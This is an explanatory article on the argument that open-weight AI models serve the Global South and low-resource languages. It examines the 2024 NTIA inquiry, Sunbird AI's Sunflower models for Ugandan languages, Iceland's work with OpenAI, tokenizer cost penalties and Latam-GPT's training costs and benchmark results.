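# Open-weight AI models and access for the Global South and low-resource languages

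## The argument and the 2024 US inquiry into open-weight models

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and retrain. Advocates say such models matter most to two overlapping groups: the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) and speakers of low-resource languages. These languages have little digital text or speech to train a model on, even if many people speak them. They argue that companies selling access to their own models have little reason to serve either group, while local universities, start-ups and ministries can build on a free model. This argument came before the US government in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public what to do about open-weight models.

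### What a developer releases

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes each new token from the ones before it, using billions of stored numbers called weights. During training, a computer uses the model to predict each next token in a body of text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. The training text for a large model runs to trillions of tokens, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The trained weights are saved in a file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

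The developer of a closed model keeps that file. Customers use the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests to someone else's computers, usually priced per token. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file online, and NTIA listed three consequences. Outsiders can customise the model in ways the developer never planned. The developer can no longer see what users do or take the file back. Users can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending data to the developer. Structured access is a middle option that gives outsiders controlled use of a model, sometimes including the chance to retrain it, without giving them the weights.

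Customising starts from an existing model, called the base model. Continued pretraining trains it on a large body of raw text, for example in a new language. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a way of responding. NTIA used "fine-tune" loosely for both, and gave the example of using text from a language or culture missing from the original training data.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) pointed out that open-source software comes with a licence that allows unrestricted use and modification. Many developers, however, publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses. Meta forbids a range of uses of its Llama 2 model and does not publish the training data. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) put Llama in the most open of four categories,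 but added in a footnote that the difficulty of placing it showed why regulators should not rely on such distinctions. Without the training data, someone adapting a model to a small language cannot directly check how much of the language the model has already seen.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom write the argument out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it looks like this:

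1. Small markets do not repay a company's effort. Collecting text, paying speakers to check the output and supporting users all cost money, and a small or poor population brings in little revenue.
2. Outsiders cannot afford to train a competitive model from scratch.
3. Open weights remove most of that cost, because the expensive part of the training is already done.
4. Local groups have the knowledge and the motive to do the rest. They speak the language, know what people need, and care about the result whether or not it makes a profit.
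5. Local control keeps data at home and keeps the service running, whatever a foreign company later decides about prices, terms or product lines.

The conclusion is that publishing weights lets these groups build what companies neglect, and that restricting publication would take this away from them.

All five premises are empirical, but some have much stronger evidence than others. The second is the easiest to support. NTIA reported that Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Meta cited estimates that training a next-generation language model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years.

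CDT supported the third premise with examples of low prices. Researchers had turned Llama into the chatbot Vicuna for about $300, into Alpaca for under $600 and into Koala for around $100. All three projects trained the model to hold a conversation or follow instructions, using language it had already learned. Adding a language that barely appears in its training data takes far more text, which someone must first find. So "most of that cost" may be accurate for the computing but not for the whole project.

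The fifth premise is that data can stay local and the service will keep running. The first part is close to a technical fact. CDT noted that Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, can run on a laptop or even a phone without an internet connection. A larger model usually needs a rented data centre, though, so the data goes to the data centre's owner. The second part depends only partly on the technology. No one else can delete a downloaded model, but running it still requires machines that someone has to pay for.

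The first premise is the most likely to change over time. A model trained on the whole web picks up some ability in small languages even if the company never decided to serve them, and offering them to customers may add almost no cost. If closed models become good at a language this way, the case for open weights in that language rests mostly on the fifth premise, which concerns who controls the system. Closed models' ability has to be measured separately for each language.

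The argument also depends on the value judgement that people ought to have useful AI in their own language, and that this is worth some added risk of misuse. Measurement cannot settle whether that judgement is right, but a government deciding whether to restrict open weights has to take a position on it.

### How the inquiry arose and what it asked

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and then report to the president. NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26 and accepted comments until March 27.

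NTIA asked nine questions, most with several parts. They covered what "open" should mean, how the risks compare with those of closed models, what the benefits are, whether also publishing training data or code would change the picture, what safeguards work, what the legal and business effects are, who should regulate and how, how to plan when the technology keeps changing, and what else NTIA should consider. None mentions a language or a developing country. The closest are questions about unequal access across jurisdictions, human rights "within and outside of the United States", and which countries the US should work with. The question on equity gives healthcare, education, criminal justice and housing as examples. In the introduction, NTIA suggested that open models could foster growth among "less resourced actors", but the users it then described were small businesses, academic institutions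 and underfunded entrepreneurs.

The inquiry also had a size limit. The executive order defined its target as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), and NTIA treated anything under 10 billion as outside its scope. The inquiry therefore mostly did not consider restricting the models that a group with little money can most easily run, such as Mistral 7B, which has 7.3 billion parameters. NTIA admitted that the cutoff was unreliable, since newer small models keep matching the performance of older large ones.

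### What NTIA concluded

NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events, and published its report in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology allow, and assessed benefits the same way. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. Developers remained free to publish model weights. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the inquiry in January 2025.

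The NTIA report offers little support for the access argument. One sentence mentions communities that large AI companies would not otherwise serve, because serving them "may be less economically viable or the interest too niche". This is almost exactly the argument's first premise, but NTIA presents it as a possibility and gives no example. The next sentence adds that this could strengthen the national AI workforce, so NTIA seems to have had American communities at least partly in mind. At the end of a paragraph on start-ups, NTIA also says that open models contribute to international development and to narrowing the global digital divide, both goals of a US-led UN General Assembly resolution. It gives no figures for this claim and names no project.

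NTIA paid much more attention to developing countries as places where the US could gain influence. In the report's *Geopolitical Considerations* section, it reasoned that other states may not want to spend the time and money to build their own model industry if US open models are available. It counted this as a benefit because a global ecosystem would then grow around American models and leave the US better placed to set norms. It recommended working with allies on "creating a narrative" about the innovation and competition that US open models bring, and expected this to increase adoption in developing countries. It added that developing partners with access to US models might use models from "countries of concern" less, if at all.

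NTIA's argument is a valid one for publishing weights, and it supports the same policy as the access argument, but for a different reason. Under the access argument, a country uses a free model as a base for building its own capacity, whereas NTIA sees it as partly an advantage that the country will not bother to build a full industry. These goals are compatible if a ministry only wants to adapt Llama to its own languages, but they conflict once the country wants to train a rival model.

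NTIA also added a caveat that bears on both the third and fourth premises. It wrote that weights alone may not bring lasting benefits, and that benefits are more likely where there is also training data, compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that models need), skilled people and research funding. Without these, there could seem to be many players while a few companies still held most of the compute and talent. NTIA mentioned in passing the claim that open-source software has increased global inequality despite adding trillions to the world economy. The caveat is especially serious for low-resource languages, because a shortage of training data is what makes them low-resource.

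### Who made the case in the comments

Five of the comments show how widely the argument had spread by March 2024. Two came from companies, Meta and Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models. Another two came from US policy groups that favour openness, CDT and the Open Technology Institute, where Trivedi and Meysenburg worked. The fifth, ACLU (2024), is a joint letter from the American Civil Liberties Union and three other civil-rights and policy organisations. It is the most sceptical of the five about access.

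| Comment | Interest | Low-resource languages named | Developing countries named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Publishes Llama and wants developers everywhere to build on US technology | Asturian, Luganda, Urdu | The Global South as a whole |
| CDT | Campaigns for digital civil liberties; opposes broad limits on open models | Those of Southeast Asia, as a group | The Global South as a whole |
| Trivedi and Meysenburg | Campaign for equal access to technology; favour open models | None | India and Brazil, as partners of the US |
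| Hugging Face | Hosts open models, so gains when there are more of them | None | None |
| ACLU | Wants independent audits of AI in housing, hiring and credit | None | None |

Meta made the broadest claim. It said it had heard from the UN and from unnamed governments across the Global South that open-source AI could help them reach the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and it called such AI a "force multiplier" for delivering public services. In the same comment, it was open about the commercial and national stakes, arguing that the US should make its technology "the standard on which developers around the world build" and that restrictions would leave a gap for other countries to fill. Meta had an obvious reason to argue this, since its own models were the leading candidates for that standard. Its report of what those governments want is therefore weak evidence, though the development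 claim may still be true.

Meta's better, concrete example is No Language Left Behind, its project for translation between 200 languages. The project's model, NLLB-200, translates directly between any two of them. Meta listed Asturian, Luganda and Urdu among the low-resource languages it covers, and reported that the technology helps Wikipedia editors translate information from their native and preferred languages. Whether a language is "low-resource" has little to do with its number of speakers, since Urdu has well over a hundred million and Asturian a few hundred thousand.

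NLLB-200 is awkward evidence for the argument, though, because a very large company built it for languages that are supposedly not worth a large company's effort. One can fairly answer that Meta built it as research, which suggests that the first premise holds better for products than for research projects. Meta also released the model for non-commercial use only, so a start-up in Kampala could download the weights and study them but could not sell a translation service built on them. And because Meta did the language work itself, the example provides little evidence about whether local groups can do it.

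CDT came closest to making the whole argument, in a single paragraph. It wrote that most big commercial open models were dominated by English, but that Llama 2 had let researchers train models for Southeast Asian languages that better reflected local norms, values and law. CDT thus described a gap, a base model and an adaptation, in the same order as the argument. It also mentioned Aya, an open multilingual model, as a way to reach places that the dominant closed systems serve badly. One of the two papers it cited for Llama's spread beyond English describes SeaLLMs, a family of models for Southeast Asia. These came from a research laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than from a community group as in the fourth premise.

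CDT also offered evidence on the fifth premise from its interviews with organisations that build on these models. They complained that frequent changes to closed models' versions, APIs and terms of service make it hard to keep a product stable. CDT added that fine-tuning done through one company's API cannot be moved to another provider. This evidence was not specific to poor countries, but the problems would presumably be worst where organisations cannot afford to do the work twice.

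The other three comments discuss access only in general terms. Trivedi and Meysenburg include a section on "community control", in which technologists and community leaders work together on local needs. Their best example is OpenCellular, a project that shared software and hardware designs so that places without mobile coverage could start their own networks. They do not extend the example to neglected languages, though it would easily apply, and the people they picture learning to code are "from all over the country", meaning the United States.

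Hugging Face had the most to gain from more open models, yet it made one of the sharper objections. It wrote that availability is different from accessibility, since people without the computers or skills to host a model cannot do much with its weights. When users don't need to customise the model, a well-resourced API reaches far more people. A farmer with a phone can use a service but not a file of weights. If a closed service already handles her language well, the open weights add nothing for her until somebody local turns them into something better or cheaper.

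The ACLU coalition welcomed openness because it helps auditors look for discrimination. On access, it quoted the researchers David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who hold that even the most open systems "do not, on their own, ensure democratic access". The coalition's own reason was that few organisations can afford the machines to train or run a large model, so most rent from a handful of cloud companies that also sell their own closed models. No rule required those companies to host open models, or to host them on fair terms. The coalition had American competition policy in mind, but its argument applies at least as strongly to a country with no large data centre.

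### From access to independence

The fifth premise can also stand alone as a claim about national independence. A government may want a model hosted in its own country and under its own law, even if a foreign API already handles its languages well. Meta told NTIA in 2024 that other countries were fielding strong competitors partly from "a desire to maintain independence from the U.S." It argued that the US should therefore not restrict American models, because restrictions would push those countries further towards building their own models or using ones from elsewhere.

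Argued this way, the case no longer depends on small markets, and better closed models do not weaken it, but it is more demanding. While a university that wants a decent Luganda chatbot can use the best base model available this year, a government that wants independence also has to consider where the next one will come from. Adapting a model does not teach anyone how to train its successor, and the developer has not promised to publish it. The ACLU coalition warned NTIA that large developers may profit from what outsiders build on their open models and later withdraw that openness, knowing that smaller developers probably lack the resources to carry on alone.

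## Sunflower: adapting open models to the languages of Uganda

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, has done more or less what the advocates described to NTIA. It took open-weight Qwen 3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained them further on Ugandan languages and put the results online. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes the two resulting models, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters. Ugandans speak about 40 languages from several families, and the team tested its models on the 31 for which it could find a professional translator.

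The team chose to cover one whole country because neighbouring languages share vocabulary, grammar and subject matter. What the model learns about related languages can then help it handle a language with very little text.

### How Sunbird built the models

Sunbird began by collecting text that was already digital, from web pages, Ugandan news, public translation datasets and Bibles in 28 languages, some of them in archaic wording. It added its own SALT dataset, which has translations of 25,000 sentences. Much of what exists in these languages is on paper or on the radio, so the team also scanned out-of-print books, textbooks and dictionaries, and obtained talk shows from Simba FM, a Ugandan station. It transcribed more than 500 hours of these shows with Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser, which it had fine-tuned on ten Ugandan languages. For the languages with the least text,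 it made more by machine-translating English sentences with a version of Meta's NLLB. After cleaning, the collection had about 750 million characters in some 40 languages, very roughly the length of 1,200 novels.

Sunbird AI then continued pretraining Qwen 3 on this text. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 8 hours on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, and the smaller one about 6 hours on four. Even at $5 per chip-hour, the larger run's 64 chip-hours would cost $320. The model page, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B*, lists the shorter run for the larger model, which would make it cheaper still. The computing was cheap even though this project, unlike the cheap Llama projects that CDT cited, had to teach the model languages that were mostly close to new to it. The $320 excludes failed runs, salaries and data collection, for which Sunbird had grants from the Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International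 Development Research Centre.

The model could now continue a text in Acholi or Lugbara, but it also had to follow instructions. Sunbird fine-tuned it on 2,347 translation tasks and 726 general requests using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuned model translated well but handled conversation poorly. Its answers contained invented facts and sometimes repeated one word endlessly. The team therefore added preference optimisation, which shows the model a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to favour the good one. In one pair, the good answer gives the title of Buganda's king as Kabaka and the bad one gives it as Mwami.

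| Step | Data | Computing | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting text and speech | 750 million characters after cleaning | Scanning and transcription | No |
| Continued pretraining | All of that text, once | 24 or 64 chip-hours | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 3,073 examples | Small | No, if the developer sells fine-tuning through its API |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of good and bad answers | Small | No, on the same condition |
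| Testing | 3,100 translated sentences | Small | No |

So the case for open weights rests mainly on continued pretraining. Fine-tuning through an API on a few thousand examples can change how a model answers, but it is unlikely to teach the model a language it barely knows. The best evidence that continued pretraining matters comes from a larger project, *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained several open models further on about 26 billion tokens, using up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips. The project first covered 20 African languages and then added 30 more. Five of the added languages, including Luganda, appear in a standard set of tests. A model trained only on the first 20 languages averaged 32.0 on those five, no better than its base model. Including text in the added languages raised the average to 48.6.

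Yu and colleagues also found that a base model's general ability mattered more than how well it already handled African languages. Qwen 3 started behind Google's open Gemma 3 but finished ahead of it after adaptation, so Sunbird's choice of base looks sensible. However, adaptation lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's score on English tasks from 83.4 to 79.9.

Having the weights also let Sunbird make changes that ordinary APIs don't offer. It published compressed copies, which can run without a dedicated graphics chip according to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-GGUF*. For *Sunflower-Speech*, it connected its tuned version of Whisper directly to the larger model's internals, so the system processes speech without first transcribing it.

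### Where Sunflower wins and loses

For the main test, a language model generated 100 English sentences set in 20 everyday settings, such as a bank, a clinic, a farm and a local council. Professional translators then put each sentence into all 31 languages. Akera and colleagues scored translation in both directions with chrF and BLEU. chrF measures how many short strings of characters the machine's translation shares with the human one, on a scale of 0 to 1. BLEU does the same with strings of words, on a scale of 0 to 100. chrF is more lenient for languages like Luganda that build long words out of many parts, because a nearly correct word still gets some credit.

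| Model | chrF into English | chrF from English | BLEU into English | BLEU from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower-32B | 0.435 | 0.357 | 20.6 | 7.6 |
| Sunflower-14B | 0.419 | 0.366 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, closed) | 0.408 | 0.301 | 18.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, closed) | 0.354 | 0.235 | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Grok-3 (xAI, closed) | 0.347 | 0.247 | 13.5 | 6.3 |

Averaged over both directions, Sunflower-32B scored 0.400 on chrF, more than twice the 0.192 of its base model, the unadapted 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Its lead over Gemini is much smaller and depends on the measure. From English into the local languages, Sunflower is clearly ahead on chrF but level with Gemini on BLEU.

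Akera and colleagues say that Sunflower-32B did best in 24 of the 31 languages, although their tables show 25. Three of the six losses are Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Luganda, the languages with the most text online. The other three are Kupsabiny, Pokot and Kwamba, where every model did badly. Those scores were mostly around 0.2, about what unadapted Qwen averaged overall, so they probably reflect little more than shared names and chance overlaps of letters. Sunflower's real advantage is in the languages between these two groups, which have enough text for a local team to find but not enough on the web for Google to have picked up. For example, it scored 0.452 when translating Lugbara into English, while Gemini scored 0.250.

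These results warrant caution because Sunbird designed the test itself and used only 100 sentences per language. Google and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then, so a 2025 win over GPT-4o is weak evidence that Sunflower would beat what those companies sell now.

Translation was also the team's main goal, and the model is weaker at other tasks. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge, Sunflower-32B averaged 41.7% across Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. Unadapted Qwen got 28.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o got 64.8%. Training on a few hundred million characters of Ugandan text can teach a model to read a chemistry question in Luganda without teaching it the chemistry needed to answer. Akera and colleagues write that Sunflower beat all the open models they compared, but a table in their appendix shows Gemma 3 27B slightly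 ahead, at 43.1%.

Volunteers who tried the models found more problems. Sunflower did not understand slang, made mistakes with single words, and answered questions about things that do not exist. When asked something in Dopadhola, it might reply in Acholi, a related language with more training text. By May 2026 Sunbird had put the smaller model through another round of reinforcement learning, meant to make it more accurate and fluent. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B* still lists the 2025 translation scores, so the size of any improvement is unknown. In June 2026 Sunbird AI's Hugging Face page also had adaptations of the newer Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Once a team has the data, it can move to a better base model fairly cheaply, as long as someone keeps publishing new ones.

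### Do closed models neglect these languages?

Sunflower's best rival was a closed model that Google built for worldwide use. On average, it was far better at Ugandan languages than the open model Sunbird started from. These results suggest that the access argument is too simple when it assumes companies neglect small languages.

Closed models also did better in broader tests. *IrokoBench* (2024) compared models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in African languages, and GPT-4o beat the best open model, Gemma 2 27B, by 21.9 points. *AfroBench* (2023), since updated with newer models, covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, and found a smaller gap between English and African languages in closed models than in open ones. In January 2026 Yu and colleagues still described open models as behind closed ones, with the widest gap in African languages.

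Closed models have also kept improving. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested how well models could parse the grammar of sentences in African languages by identifying which word each word depends on. Given one example, GPT-4o got 46.1% right, the later GPT-5.2 got 56.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69.7%. Closed models also do much better than open ones on speech. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, reports that Gemini correctly identified the African language being spoken 96% of the time, while two open Qwen models did so 2% and 4% of the time.

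However, "neglect" fairly describes the treatment of some languages. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) averaged GPT-4o's AfroBench scores on three tasks for each of 15 languages. The average was 74.4% for Swahili, 56.4% for Luganda and 37.0% for Wolof, a major language of Senegal. *IrokoBench* found that the languages with the lowest scores were those with the least text on the web. Benchmarks also favour bigger languages. AfriMMLU includes only three of Sunflower's 31 languages, the same three in which closed models beat Sunflower at translation, so a company could raise its AfriMMLU score without improving in Lugbara. Even for the languages that benchmarks cover, the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English, and that translating into African languages was especially hard.

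The premise is therefore too broad. Closed models serve the largest African languages better than unadapted open models do, and sometimes better than adapted ones. They are weak in languages with little text online, and a team can fix that only by collecting more.

Adaptation does not always help either. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested models as tutors of African languages, with GPT-5.2 grading the answers, and the AfriqueLLM models did worse than the unadapted models they came from. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues stopped after continued pretraining, partly because instruction data in African languages is scarce. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* reports comparing instruction-tuned versions, so this may not be the whole explanation.

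### Iceland's arrangement with OpenAI

A community can also ask a company to improve its closed model. Iceland did this in 2023, working with OpenAI on GPT-4's Icelandic. According to OpenAI, the country's president took the initiative and private industry helped. Nextatlas' *GPT 4 for Icelandic Language* reports that forty volunteers wrote prompts in Icelandic, then picked and corrected the best of GPT-4's four answers to each. OpenAI then used the corrections in training. In November 2023 Miðeind, the Icelandic language technology company that took part, announced that GPT-4's Icelandic had improved.

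This route spared Icelanders from finding chips or hosting anything, and it put the improvement straight into a product that people already used. It also shows that a company will sometimes work on a language with only a few hundred thousand speakers. But OpenAI keeps the weights, so Iceland cannot take the improved model elsewhere, and it cannot insist that the next one be as good.

Other communities would find Iceland's deal with OpenAI hard to copy. Lugbara and Ateso each have more than a million speakers in Uganda, so Iceland cannot have got its deal because of its number of speakers. Iceland is a rich state with one dominant language, and it had prepared for years. The Government of Iceland's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) says that an earlier state programme had left the country better equipped than most small language communities, and it has a section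 on dealing with foreign technology companies. The head of Almannarómur, Iceland's centre for language technology, told ArcticToday that Iceland could approach those companies only because of the work of local experts. Iceland did not rely on OpenAI alone. Miðeind and the University of Iceland also joined a €7 million European project to build a language model for Germanic languages.

In *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs proposes a playbook for applying what Iceland learned to other less-resourced languages. The Welsh government has since made its own agreement with OpenAI, and Maginative's *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT* reports that the company was also working on Hausa and Yoruba. Welsh, like Icelandic, has a well-funded government behind it, and Hausa and Yoruba each have tens of millions of speakers,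 but Lugbara has neither advantage.

For languages in that position, the sponsor is more often a donor. *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one such effort in Malawi. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a much broader one, with projects in health, farming and justice. Sunflower had donors too. Open weights let Sunbird start without a company's permission, but the work still needed funding.

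### Why the same sentence costs more in Luganda

Even a closed model that handles a language well may cost more to use in that language. API providers charge by the token, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary that its developer derived mostly from English and other common languages. As a result, a Luganda word often breaks into several tokens, while a frequent English word is usually just one.

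Take a sentence that Sunflower-14B wrote when asked to explain photosynthesis in Luganda. It says that plants make their own food using light, water and carbon dioxide. The Luganda has 15 words and the English translation in the paper has 17. Somide measured an average of 2.52 tokens per word for Luganda and 1.22 for English with GPT-5's tokenizer, and used a price, as of June 12, 2026, of $10 per million tokens that the model writes. If GPT-5 gave the same answer, the cost would be:

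- **Luganda:** 15 words × 2.52 tokens ≈ 38 tokens, or about $0.00038
- **English:** 17 words × 1.22 tokens ≈ 21 tokens, or about $0.00021

A million such answers would cost about $378 in Luganda and $207 in English, so Luganda costs roughly 1.8 times as much. Somide's figure is 2.07, but it compares tokens per word, and Luganda tends to fit more meaning into each word. The ratio also varies by sentence. The Luganda sentence here borrows "photosynthesis" and "carbon dioxide" from English, which probably makes it cheaper than average.

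The cost difference is negligible for one farmer's question but could determine whether a national advice line is affordable, especially in Amharic, which has its own script and needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English. The extra tokens also take time to generate and use up the limited amount of text that a model can process at once.

Open weights alone do not remove this problem. Whoever runs an open model pays for machines instead of tokens, but the model still writes one token at a time, so a sentence with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long. Qwen 3's tokenizer is worse than GPT-5's for African languages in the Latin alphabet, averaging 2.17 times as many tokens per word as English, compared with 1.79 for GPT-5's. Akera and colleagues describe no change to Qwen's vocabulary, so Sunflower presumably has the same problem.

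A team with the weights could change that by adding common pieces of Luganda words to the vocabulary and training the model to use them, which an API customer cannot do. Somide suggests that 10,000 to 50,000 new tokens could greatly reduce the penalty for African languages. The original developer can also expand the vocabulary for everyone. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged it from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 and trained on far more multilingual text. The average penalty for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.3 times English to 3.2 times.

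## Latam-GPT and the cost of a regional model

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) built Latam-GPT using the same method as Sunbird. It continued pretraining the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had released in July 2024, on more than a thousand times as much text as Sunbird had used. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, presented the model on February 10, 2026, and CENIA published the weights on June 1.

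Latam-GPT's main languages are Spanish and Portuguese, neither of which is low-resource. CENIA complained instead that foreign models know too little about Latin America. When CENIA's engineers asked ChatGPT for recent Chilean books, it offered little besides Pablo Neruda, who died in 1973, according to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*. Test results partly support the complaint. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models in Spanish on local culture, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 88.0 on Spain but 81.5 on Latin America. The larger Mistral-large scored 87.6 and 85.4. The two sets of questions may not be equally hard, but bigger general models already seem to be closing much of the gap.

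Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026) describes Latam-GPT as an open platform that others can build on and a step towards "technological sovereignty". CENIA did not intend it to outperform those models.

### How CENIA built it

*LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) counts 15 countries, 33 institutional alliances and over 200 collaborators in the project. CENIA's later model card, which a user has reposted on Hugging Face, puts the number of institutions above 75. The institutions supplied material such as court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

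In the talk *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), the head of pretraining, explains why the team wanted this material. A few words are extremely common in web text, and most are rare. Latin American names and dialect words are among the rare ones, so a model seldom sees them and learns little about them. The team therefore looked for text in which they are common, much of it in libraries and archives that web crawlers had never reached. The training plan had 240 billion tokens of general text, followed by 60 billion of higher-quality text that included questions and answers. Instruction fine-tuning followed.

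The model card confirms that Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters and lists about 297 billion tokens of training text. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) earlier reported around 50 billion parameters, which matches no size of Llama 3.1. The card gives no budget, but Marca Chile puts the funding at close to $550,000, mainly from CAF, the region's development bank. Rivero divides the same total differently, with $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF.

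### What the training cost

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For Latam-GPT, that comes to:

6 × 70 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10²³ operations

An Nvidia H200 chip can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of its rated maximum. At that rate, the run needs about 87,500 chip-hours, or four weeks on 128 chips.

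Florez puts the cost at $360,000, or a plausible $4.11 per chip-hour. His estimate of six days on 128 chips is much less plausible, because each chip would have to run at nearly twice its rated maximum for the 16-bit arithmetic normally used in training. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost $437,500. Both figures fit within $550,000, but they leave only $112,500 to $190,000 for failed runs, testing, collecting text from 20 countries and salaries. The partner institutions must have covered much of those costs themselves.

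| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $4.11 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B on 300 billion more tokens (Latam-GPT) | 1.26 × 10²³ | 87,500 | $360,000 |
| A 31-billion-parameter base on the same text | 5.6 × 10²² | 38,750 | $159,000 |
| Meta's original training of Llama 3.1 70B on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $18 million |

By this estimate, Meta's free weights saved CENIA about 98% of the computing, which strongly supports the access argument's claim that the expensive part is already done. Florez also estimates that training a model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million. A region could raise that much, but the model would be trained on less than a seventh as much text as Llama was.

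### What the training achieved

CENIA released the weights without test results, so an outside researcher, Vladimir Araujo, tested the model. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Araujo, 2026) compares Latam-GPT with Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and with two newer, smaller open models. Two of the tests, CHOCLO and Trueque, came from CENIA. CHOCLO has 104,847 questions on regional culture, generated from Wikidata, and Trueque has 500 questions collected from Latin American users and reviewed by people.

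| Test, in Spanish (% correct) | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

These results are disappointing. Latam-GPT's lead over Llama on CHOCLO is too consistent to be luck, but it is under two points. On Trueque, the lead is 13 questions, which could easily be luck, and Gemma beats both models by a wide margin. On academic subjects, Latam-GPT is almost 16 points behind Llama.

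Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it is trained on new text. He could not prove it because CENIA had not published the version from before instruction tuning, and Meta may instead have done the tuning better. Florez's talk makes forgetting more likely, because it shows accuracy on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, falling from 73% to 63% during continued pretraining. The team tried making smaller adjustments to the weights and mixing science and mathematics text back in, but the released model still seems to have lost a good deal.

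Araujo also asks whether the region needed to train a model. With retrieval, CENIA could put its text in a searchable database and have a program pass the relevant pages to whatever model is answering, including a closed one. This would probably work well for questions about Chilean food or Peruvian festivals. It would help much less with Lugbara, because a model that reads a language badly cannot make good use of pages written in it. The case for retraining a model is therefore weaker for Latam-GPT than for Sunflower.

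That could change if Latam-GPT covered Indigenous languages, but so far it hardly does. Brookings describes a corpus that includes Indigenous languages and discusses the difficulties of Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun. But the model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported, and warns of limited performance in other languages. Marca Chile says Indigenous languages will be added gradually. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity would probably take "at least a decade".

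Latam-GPT shows little sign of wide use yet. Brookings reported in 2025 that several Chilean municipalities were testing the model to reduce school dropout and improve health services. In late July 2026, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page showed 891 downloads. That count can understate use, since one download can serve a whole ministry. But in October, TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) still described Latam-GPT as a base for later services rather than a finished application.

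### Running the model every year

Someone also has to pay to keep the model running. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes of memory. An H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for the conversation, so the model needs two. Compressing each weight to 4 bits reduces the total to 35 gigabytes, so the model fits on one much cheaper chip, but it also makes the model somewhat less accurate.

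Running two H200s all year at $4.11 an hour each costs about $72,000. A pair could probably handle dozens of conversations at once. A national service might need ten pairs, which would cost $720,000 a year, more than the reported budget for building Latam-GPT.

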